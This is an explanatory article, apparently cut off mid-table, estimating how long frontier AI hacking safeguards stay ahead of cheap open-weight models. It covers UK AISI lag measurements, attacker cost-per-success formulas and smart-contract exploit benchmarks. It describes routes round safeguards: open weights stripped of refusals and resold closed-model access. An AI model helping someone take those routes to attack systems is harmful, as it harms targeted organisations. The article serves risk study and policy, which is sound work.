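# How long frontier AI safeguards stay ahead of cheap, unguarded models on specific misuse tasks

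## What frontier safeguards protect, and what a lag measures

Frontier AI safeguards are restrictions that developers of the most capable AI models place on dangerous uses, chiefly hacking and making biological weapons. A restriction stops mattering for a given task once a cheap model without it can do the same task. Several research groups have tried to measure how many months that takes and how much it costs.

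Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released in June 2026, to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a computer. Anthropic blocks the request. When can the same person, with a few hundred dollars to spend, get the exploit from a model that does not refuse?

The word "refuse" is a simplification. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic runs separate AI systems, called classifiers, alongside Fable 5 to detect misuse. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. For someone who wanted the stronger model's skill, this is much the same as a refusal.

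Anthropic blocks only some requests related to hacking. In July 2026 it published a list that sorts them into four groups. It prohibits some outright, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" requests, including exploit development and penetration testing, which security professionals do every day, "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". It allows most low-risk work but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin, and it does not intend to block ordinary defensive work. What gets blocked also changes between versions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

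### Closed models, open weights and two kinds of safeguard

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can filter, monitor and cut off use. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training process. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.) For misuse the distinction hardly matters, since the weights are enough to run the model. It matters more that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can recall the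 copies of an open one.

Safeguards are either model-level or system-level. A model-level safeguard is a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which the developer trains into the model. A system-level safeguard is a protection around the model, such as classifiers, monitoring, account bans or user vetting.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* shows how elaborate the vetting can get. It lets approved security professionals past some of the blocks, in three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, and they must show a government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Exploit development requires the middle tier, which is open only to organizations, with up to 75 users each, that can provide evidence of real security work. For the top tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, Anthropic and the US government review each applicant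 together. Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and the company can withdraw access at any time.

All of this depends on the developer controlling the machines that run the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model on their own or rented hardware, with no classifier unless they install one, no account to ban, and no log that the developer can read. A company that hosts an open-weight model may add filters, but its customers can switch to another host. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that the developer can no longer withdraw the model or improve its safeguards as weaknesses are found. Model-level safeguards are included in the released weights, but people who have the weights can often remove them.

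### Unguarded equivalents

An unguarded equivalent is a model without effective safeguards that does a given misuse task about as well as a guarded frontier model. It takes three public forms.

The simplest case is an open-weight model that rarely refuses to begin with. AISI met few refusals when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two candidates for the best open-weight hacking model of mid-2026. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code), but this barely affected the tests.

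Another kind of unguarded model is an open-weight model from which someone has removed the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. But users don't have to remove the refusals themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then download and run. They expect the risk from the largest models to concentrate among well-resourced actors, because those models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify. This holds for someone who must run the model alone, but less so if a commercial host will run it for anyone who pays by the token (a fragment of text, the unit in which providers bill).

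Illicitly resold access to a closed model differs from the other two because the model itself is guarded. An intermediary with an account sells use of it to people the developer would have turned away. The buyer gets past vetting and bans, but the classifiers still run on the developer's servers and check every request, so how unguarded the access is depends on what the intermediary's account can do. Anthropic treats serving customers through its verification program without approval as grounds for removal.

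Resold access has no lag to measure, since the buyer gets the frontier model itself. Comparisons of open and closed weights therefore leave it out.

### Release-date lag, and three later dates

Release-date lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it on a stated test. It is especially useful because outsiders can calculate it from only two release dates and one set of test results.

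Even release dates need care, because a model's weights may come out days or months after its announcement. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced its model Kimi K3 and opened a hosted version on July 16, 2026, then published the weights eleven days later. OpenAI published the weights for the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, 264 days after announcing the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes both cases and recommends recording four milestones for each model: announcement, hosted availability, weight availability, and the point at which a particular kind of actor can use it.

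For defenders, the same interval is a preparation window, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its arrival in an unguarded equivalent. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to a small group of organizations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later described the purpose as giving defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. Defenders who get the restricted model benefit most from such a window. It can also close before any open-weight model catches up if someone resells or steals access.

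We can't tell from either interval when a person with little money will carry out a hack. Three other dates matter for that: when a given actor can first afford the task, when such an actor has a working setup, and when harm occurs. These dates can be far apart, as an invented example shows.

| Date | Invented event | Months since the closed release |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | A developer releases closed model A, which can do a certain hacking task. Its safeguards block the task. | 0 |
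| June 1 | Another developer publishes the weights of model B, which matches A on the task and rarely refuses. Each completed task costs about $4,000. | 5 |
| September 1 | Cheaper hosting brings the cost down to $400. | 8 |
| November 1 | A lone hacker with $500 has connected B to the tools it needs and can tell when it has succeeded. | 10 |
| March 1 | The hacker's first victim loses data. | 14 |

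The release-date lag here is five months, and the harm from this hacker comes nine months after that. A criminal group with $100,000 could have started in June, though, and a buyer of resold access to A could have in January. The five-month lag therefore measures when one route to harm opened, which is neither the earliest nor the latest date for harm.

Each gap in the table has a real example. For affordability, Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. For anyone without such hardware, there is a wide gap between what Commey calls "downloadable" and "usable". Prices and model sizes do fall, however. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier models from at most a year earlier.

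A working setup takes more than the model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, argues that open weights replace the developer's usage fees with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance, evaluation, and checking the results. A cheap model that produces many false leads can cost more overall than an expensive one, because somebody has to sift through them. The paper covers defenders as much as attackers, but the costs look similar for both.

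The date when harm begins is the hardest to pin down. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, had argued that GLM-5.3 reached the hacking ability that made Mythos Preview famous, and that over a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out there was little public evidence of much change. On October 30, after a run of critical software flaws and reported hacks, he largely stood by the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but was "nervous about it". His reason for expecting a delay seems sound whether or not the claim holds up. An exploit for the Firefox browser, for example, harms nobody until an attacker puts it on a website and a Firefox user visits. The evidence for the claim is weaker, since a month of public reports will miss intrusions not yet found or disclosed.

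### Whose few hundred dollars

A low-resource actor is a person or small group with little money and limited expertise. Sources differ on how little and how limited, and often don't specify. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University posted online in August 2026, collected every description of the people that twelve AI developers worry about in their safety policies. Amazon's policy describes a hacker with undergraduate-level understanding of the field. The developer Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing, which combines modest skill with a large budget. Some policies use "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without further detail. DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major open-weight developers, who cannot take back a release, have mostly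 published no such description.

Zhang's remedy is to score an actor on six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The money scale has five tiers. The lowest two are under $1,000 and $1,000 to $50,000, and the highest is above $10 million. Zhang based the boundaries on what past attackers spent, drawing partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which fell in the two lowest tiers. This spending is an unreliable guide to hackers' budgets, because a successful thief recovers the money and can spend it on the next attempt.

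Two of Zhang's examples show why the separate scores are useful. One is a lone graduate researcher with real expertise, under $1,000 and several months to spend. The other is a gang of five with at least $50,000, little knowledge of its target, and a week at most. Both could be called low-resource, but they would reach the same capability at quite different times. Zhang also takes a category from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, that may be more useful for hacking. It describes one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks and up to $10,000. The person in the opening question has less money and possibly less skill.

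### Marginal risk

Even an affordable, unguarded equivalent of a frontier model may change little if other tools could already do the job. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) designed a framework for assessing marginal risk and judged the research of the time insufficient to say how large it was for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described broad agreement that open-weight models should be compared with existing alternatives, including closed models and other technologies.

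The comparison changes over time, as Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked an AI model into finding it when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate that bypass as severe. It would rate the same output today as zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Fable 5, which it aims to block from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. By that rule, part of the safeguard loses its purpose as soon as an unguarded model that can find the same flaws becomes widely available.

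Judging each release only by the risk it adds can understate the total risk. The first open-weight model to match a frontier hacking ability adds a lot of risk, and the next one adds little beyond that. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound across successive releases into a substantial one, even if each looked acceptable on its own.

### What a lag has to state

A lag given only in months is therefore hard to use, first because it varies by task. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the closed frontier on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on simulated network attacks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts its successor, GLM-5.3, further behind on hacking than the four months Epoch AI had found for general ability. This variation is to be expected because, as Commey explains, a model can be an adequate substitute for a frontier model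 in finding flaws but not in carrying out an intrusion alone.

Measuring a lag also requires choosing a success level. An open-weight model that completes a task once in fifty attempts has in some sense caught up with a closed model that completes it every time, but the lag will be shorter by that standard than if the open-weight model must usually succeed. Failed attempts also cost money, so the cost per success can be many times the cost per attempt. Zhang asks whether a test should count success within five attempts or within a hundred, and the answer depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has.

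That makes the budget part of the result. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI said in July 2026 that readers should always interpret a model's cyber risk in light of the computing budget behind the estimate, because low-budget tests can understate what a model can do. Two models that look equal when both stop early may differ a good deal in longer runs. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Because that price is for a specific task, readers can compare it with a particular actor's budget. It is right at the top of Zhang's lowest money tier, and a few hundred dollars would not quite cover it.

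## From price per token to cost per successful task

AI providers quote prices per million tokens, but these prices are a poor guide to what a hacking task costs. A model with cheap tokens may use more of them or fail more often. The user may also have to pay for tools, hardware and a person to check the results.

CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared what they learned found 266 using 27 million. The larger run used fewer tokens per flaw, about 100,000 against 310,000, although CyberScoop mentions the token counts to show that few people could afford such research.

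Cost also depends on which tokens a model uses. An agent rereads its growing record of the task at every step, so nearly all the tokens it processes are input. In the security tests in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026), models wrote only 1% to 3% of the tokens. Providers usually charge less for input they have cached, and the cached share in these tests ranged from 4% to 90%. Two models with the same list price can therefore cost very different amounts to run. The security company XBOW, which uses AI agents to attack its customers' software and find flaws, reports in *The Rise of Affordable Models* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did poorly per dollar in its tests. XBOW attributes this to low cache use in the preview service, not to the model.

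### The formula

Let *c* be the cost of one attempt and *p* the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, someone who keeps trying until one works will need 1/*p* attempts on average. Getting started also costs something, say *S* for tools, hardware and engineering time, which the attacker can spread over *n* successfully attacked targets. So:

**expected cost per success = *c* / *p* + *S* / *n***

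This example uses invented figures and ignores set-up costs for now. An expensive model costs $15 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so each success costs about $16.70 on average. A cheap model succeeds only 5% of the time, but at $0.30 per attempt, each success costs $6 on average, about a third as much.

Now suppose a person has to check whether each attempt worked, which takes $1 of their time. The expensive model's cost per success rises to about $17.80 and the cheap model's to $26. The two break even when a check costs about 56 cents. Cheap models thus have the greatest cost advantage on tasks where software can check for success.

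Set-up is paid for once, so it adds less to the cost per success when an attacker has more targets. A $2,000 set-up adds $200 per success for an attacker with ten targets and $2 for one with a thousand. Epoch AI found that producing a Firefox exploit with GLM-5.3 cost roughly $1,000. An attacker can treat that as set-up too, because the same exploit may work on many people who haven't updated their browser.

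An expected cost is also an average. Someone with $6 can afford twenty attempts with the cheap model, which gives a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes about sixty attempts, or $18. As a rule of thumb, when each attempt is unlikely to work, a 95% chance of success requires about three times the expected cost.

### When another attempt doesn't help

The formula assumes that failures are cheap to recognize, that attempts are independent, and that a failed attempt doesn't alert the target. Real tasks often violate at least one of these assumptions.

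Checking findings is a serious expense in the search for software flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared 24 configurations of models and supporting software on real code. GLM-5.3 had the highest yield, averaging 312 security flaws and other bugs per run, against 214 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But feedback from the software's maintainers suggested that the models usually overstated how serious their findings were. An attacker can check an exploit more easily, by seeing whether it gets in.

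Independence is harder to check, and assuming it when it doesn't hold overstates how much repeated attempts help. Suppose the cheap model's 5% success rate is an average over two equally common kinds of target, one where it succeeds 10% of the time and one where it never succeeds. A hundred independent attempts at 5% would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. Against a single target picked at random from this mixture, the chance can't exceed 50%, however many attempts the attacker pays for. The $6 average still holds for an attacker who will accept any target and moves to a new one after each failure, but not for one who wants to attack a particular company.

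*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, measured this sort of clustering. In its experiment, 50 models each searched for 50 publicly known flaws ten times, for 25,000 trials in all. Results varied more than they would have if the trials were independent. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of whether cheaper models can rediscover flaws that AI systems had already found, also showed that repeated passes are correlated.

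In *Silent Failures*, the best model found about 27 of the 50 flaws in a single pass. It needed $41 of repeated scanning to have an 80% chance of finding at least 45, while a mixture of cheap models reached the same target for under $1. A plausible reason is that different models miss different flaws, so adding a second model helps more than running the same one again. However, the benchmark favored repeated scanning because it included only flaws that models find on some runs and miss on others. An attacker would also need to do further work to exploit a flaw after finding it.

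Most benchmarks have no defender to notice an attack and respond. An attacker who probes a company's live website leaves traces with each attempt, and after a dozen failures the company may have blocked the attacker or fixed the flaw. The success probability *p* then falls with each attempt, so 1/*p* calculated from the first attempt underestimates how many attempts the attacker needs.

The formula also becomes nearly useless when *p* is close to zero. If a $0.30 attempt works once in fifty tries, the estimated cost per success is $15, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about $3 to nearly $600. With no successes in fifty tries, we can only infer that a success probably costs at least $5 or so. It could cost $50 or $50,000, or the model could be unable to do the task at all. A reliable estimate requires enough attempts to produce several successes.

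### Smart contracts, where a success has a price

Few hacking tasks fit the formula's assumptions as well as attacking smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. Their code is often public, and anyone can copy the state of the blockchain into a simulator and try attacks there, where nobody notices the failures. A program can check whether an attack made money.

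Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this in a study that Anthropic published in December 2025. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a contract's code, a simulated blockchain and up to 60 minutes. It succeeds if its attack increases its balance of the blockchain's currency by at least 0.1 units.

With eight tries per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took a simulated $550 million. The models may have remembered some of these exploits, because accounts of the hacks are public. The researchers therefore also looked at contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, or about 56%, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money, so the total is a poor guide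 to what a typical contract would yield.

Every contract on the list was already known to be vulnerable, so none of this gives an attacker's cost per success. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on October 3, 2025, using contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months and kept the 2,849 that were recently traded tokens with public code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each tried every contract once, and both found two exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation.

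The researchers worked out the costs for GPT-5, which was cheaper to run:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average cost per run | $1.22 |
| Total for 2,849 contracts | $3,476 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Average simulated revenue per exploit | $1,847 |
| Average net profit per exploit | $109 |

In the formula, *c* is $1.22 per contract and *p* is 2 in 2,849, or about 0.07%, so the cost per success is more than a thousand times the cost per contract.

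Xiao and colleagues conclude that profitable autonomous exploitation is technically feasible, but the profit is weak evidence for this. It totals $218, excluding the cost of the engineers who built the system. With only two successes, the statistical range for the cost per flaw is also wide, from about $480 to $14,000. Revenue depended on timing too, as one of the contracts would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June instead of about $2,500 in October. The flaws were real, though, and an actual attacker used one of them to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

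The researchers have good reason to call their cost a rough upper bound, though, because most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. An attacker who could cheaply rule out half the candidates while keeping both vulnerable ones would halve the cost per success to $869.

Someone with $300 can pay for about 246 runs. If the contracts are selected at random from the 2,849, the chance of finding at least one exploitable flaw is about 16%. This kind of task therefore has no single date on which it becomes affordable. A person with little money can buy a small chance of success early on, and that chance grows as the cost falls.

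The study also found that the median number of tokens for a successful exploit fell by roughly two-thirds across four generations of Claude models, over about six months. (Xiao and colleagues give both 70.2% and 65.8%.) An attacker could get about three times as many successful exploits from the same computing budget. But this estimate leaves out tokens spent on contracts the models failed to exploit, which made up nearly all the cost in the October experiment, and it translates into dollars only if the price per token stays the same.

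*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on an updated version with 12 newer contracts. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all of them, for $35 million in simulated revenue, about 75% more than the next-best model. Revenue doubled about every 0.7 months among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, compared with 1.1 months among earlier ones. Anthropic also released the dataset and testing software, which lowers set-up costs for anyone repeating the work, for defense or otherwise. The update gives no new cost per flaw, so $1,738 is still the figure to use, and it comes from a closed 2025 model.

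### Longer runs and cheaper models

Low-budget tests can be especially unfair to slow, cheap models, which may simply run out of time.

Garg and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with CTI-REALM, a benchmark of defensive cybersecurity tasks. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent reads reports about hacking campaigns, searches a company's activity logs for evidence, and writes a rule to detect the attack. The benchmark normally limits the agent to 70 messages, and an agent that reaches the limit scores zero, even if it has completed some of the steps. The researchers ran 19 open-weight and 7 closed models at this limit, and then at 300 messages, a limit none of them reached.

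With a limit of 70 messages per task, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 0.69 out of 1, and the best closed model scored 0.01 lower, well within the margin of error. With a limit of 300, the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash scored highest, at 0.74, and cost $2 for all 50 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 and cost $50. DeepSeek V4-Flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks at the lower limit, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when it had enough messages to finish.

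The paper claims only parity between the best open and closed models. This seems right, since a separate run of GLM-5.3-Flash entirely at the higher limit scored 0.70, which would have put it third. The difference in cost is far too large to be noise. Price had almost no relation to score among the ten best models, although across all 26 the more expensive ones tended to score higher.

These results don't translate directly into a cost per successful hack. The score includes partial credit, so it isn't a success rate, and writing a detection rule is a different task from breaking in. The limit would cause the same problem in a hacking test, though. If an attacker would let a cheap model run for another hour, a test that stops it early will underestimate *p* and overestimate the cost per success.

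XBOW has seen something similar in offensive tests, where it runs models against real open-source applications, frozen at versions with flaws it had already found, and records which flaws they can exploit. Mythos was still the strongest, but XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, told CyberScoop that when cheap models get more time, "they come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". A buyer with more time than money may therefore do better running a cheaper model for longer.

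The most cost-effective model depends on the budget. In its tests of Grok 4.5, XBOW found GLM attractive for very small budgets and Grok better for somewhat larger ones. At higher spending, GPT-5.5 solved slightly more tasks. A single ranking by cost per success would hide this, because the models differ in the maximum number of tasks they can solve.

Ziegler also said that the approach had failed half a year earlier, when an open-source model on a long task "would just get lost". This is the near-zero case from above. A low price is worth nothing to an attacker if the model always fails, but it can make the model the best choice once it succeeds occasionally. The cost per success can therefore drop suddenly even if token prices stay the same. XBOW's evidence is plausible but limited, because it comes from the company's own tests and XBOW sells automated attacks as a service.

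### How long until a cost meets a budget

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for the models that offered the best performance for their price. The estimate combines test results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It uses the cost of running the whole benchmark, which accounts for some models using more tokens than others.

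Epoch AI's estimate is somewhat higher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the fall at 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year. The underlying report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), uses five benchmarks that cover math, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

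With a steady rate, the waiting time is easy to work out. If a success costs *C* today, the budget is *B*, and costs fall by a factor of *r* per year, then:

**months until affordable = 12 × ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*)**

Epoch AI gives a simple case. If an AI can first do some job for $50,000 and the cost falls tenfold each year, the job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two. For a less round example, take the $1,738 per flaw from the smart-contract study and a budget of $300. The cost has to fall by a factor of 5.8. The answer depends heavily on which published rate one uses:

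| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Months from $1,738 to $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lowest performance level on science questions | 40 |
| 4.6-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, best-value open-weight models on science questions | 14 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 8 |
| 31-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, highest performance level on science questions | 6 |
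| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, just after models first reach a performance level | 5 |

At the average rate, $300 would have bought about a 63% chance of success by about June 2026, according to the rule of thumb above. For a 95% chance, the cost would have to fall by another factor of three, which would take five more months.

Should anyone use these rates for a misuse task? They are probably better than nothing, but there are several reasons for doubt.

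The data are weakest for tasks that resemble hacking, which matter most here. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software, is the closest of these benchmarks to hacking, but Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for it among the best-value models. Their central estimate is a 4.7-fold fall per year, with a 90% confidence interval that runs from a 32-fold fall to a slight rise. They also left out newer benchmarks with long, many-step tasks, which better resemble an intrusion.

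Part of the general decline may also not apply to unguarded models. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold per year at first but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors arrive. An attacker whom the closed developers turn away gains little from this competition, because they depend on open-weight models, which have less markup to lose. On competition math, Gundlach and colleagues found an 11.7-fold yearly fall for the best-value models overall and a 4.7-fold fall for open-weight ones. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

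How long a capability takes to become cheap also depends on its starting cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best model has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models are larger and do more reasoning. A dangerous new capability may therefore be very expensive when it first appears. If it starts out ten times more expensive than the last one and costs fall 13-fold per year, it takes about 11 months longer to come within the same budget.

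Falling model prices don't reduce the other costs of a task. Suppose a success takes $1,000 of computing and $300 of somebody's time. After a year at the 13-fold rate, the computing costs $77 and the total is $377, so the task is only about 3.4 times cheaper. Targets also change, unlike benchmark questions. A company that fixes its security flaws can make an attack more expensive even as AI gets cheaper.

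### Who becomes worth attacking

Irregular, a security company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, makes a broader argument from the same economics in *Offense at Scale*. It argues that many organizations unknowingly rely on "attacker scarcity". Skilled attackers are few and have more valuable targets, so a software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from them even if its defenses are poor. As AI lowers the expected cost of a successful break-in, through fewer iterations or a higher success rate, such companies become worth attacking. This can happen even if AI only speeds up the steps that used to require an expert and doesn't run the whole attack.

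Irregular gives no cost figures, so we can't tell from its argument how soon or how far this goes. The smart-contract study does give a figure, $1,738 per success, at which an attacker loses money on contracts that yield $1,000 each. If the cost fell to $174, contracts that yield a few hundred dollars would be worth attacking, including many that the researchers had filtered out as too small.

Irregular also expects defenders to have the harder time, because an attacker can pick the weakest point while a defender has to protect everything and investigate every alarm. This fits a company facing many attackers at once, but it fits less well where defenders can search the same code with the same models before they release it. A developer who ran the October experiment's agent on a single new contract would have paid $1.22, while an attacker had to pay to run it on all 2,849.

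## The UK AI Security Institute's comparison on hacking tasks

In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI also published prices, but they are hard to turn into a cost per success like the one in the smart-contract study, which didn't measure a lag.

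### How matching scores gives a number of months

AISI ran the same tests on open-weight and closed models. It then looked for leading closed models that scored about as well as a new open-weight one, and counted the months between their releases. For example, GLM-5.2 did about as well on one set of tests as Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, so the lag on those tests is four months.

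Closed developers release a leading model only every few months, so a lag calculated this way changes by months at a time. For example, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If an open-weight model scores between the two, its calculated lag differs by three months depending on which one the tester treats as its match.

The method also measures the lag backward from the open-weight model, so it leaves out closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet. In July 2026 these included Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, which had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Open-weight models were already about three months behind them, and the lag was still growing. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

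AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, worked in the other direction, starting from each leading closed model and finding the first open model to match or surpass it. The lag was four months on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and at most eight months on a measure from the nonprofit METR of how long a task models can complete.

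July's lag of "4 to 7" months should be compared with the 6 to 10 months from AISI's own earlier hacking tests, because the "four to eight months" comes from outside data on general ability. By that comparison the lag narrowed, but AISI ran the earlier tests internally and has described them only briefly, so the narrowing is harder for outsiders to check than the July lag itself.

### Seventy short tasks

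AISI's "narrow" tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw, exploiting a website or breaking weak cryptography. AISI used 70 of the 96 tasks in the full set so that it could compare the results with those of older models.

| Level | Experience a person would need | AISI's example of such a person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | Data analyst | 18 |
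| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | Opportunistic cybercriminal | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | Ransomware developer | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | Veteran with knowledge of several fields | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and was scored on its average success rate. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

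More than 60% of the tasks are at the two lower levels, so the overall average mostly reflects fairly basic hacking. AISI partly addresses this by reporting that GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed models at all four levels. But the expert level has only eight tasks, each worth 12.5 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference on expert work.

AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones, which makes the token limit less of a concern. In a separate assessment, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), also rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking. It rated the model's general ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was therefore less far behind in hacking than in general ability, the reverse of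 what Barry later found for GLM-5.3.

### "The Last Ones"

Short tasks leave out much of what makes an intrusion difficult, because a real attacker must complete many steps in order and keep track of what each one revealed. AISI tests these skills with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack.

The range with the most published results is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and tries to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours for them. In the July study, each model generally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

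GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, but then stalled. More tokens would probably not have helped much, whereas in XBOW's tests cheap models overtook expensive ones when they had longer to work.

V4-Pro did worse, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading hacking model even then. V4-Pro's lag on this range must therefore be more than seven months, outside AISI's headline figure. That figure is a fair summary for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, but not for V4-Pro, which is the model with the strikingly low prices.

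AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan. In *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), Jack Clark favors a general explanation, that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalize less well than closed ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggested two reasons for a similar pattern in general ability: developers behind the frontier may optimize more for well-known benchmarks, or open models may struggle more with long tasks.

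Why a model fails matters for misuse, because someone with hacking experience could help it past one missing skill and let it carry on, whereas a model that keeps losing its plan needs supervision throughout. The steps come in sequence, so getting stuck on a difficult one can also hide a model's ability to do later ones.

AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer ranges. The number of steps completed is also a rough measure of progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses data from this range, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

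### What the prices cover

AISI published two kinds of price, one for a full-length run on the range and one for short tasks.

| What the price covers | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed price ÷ open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 | 1.8 |
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5, about $85 | V4-Pro, $1.19 | 71 |
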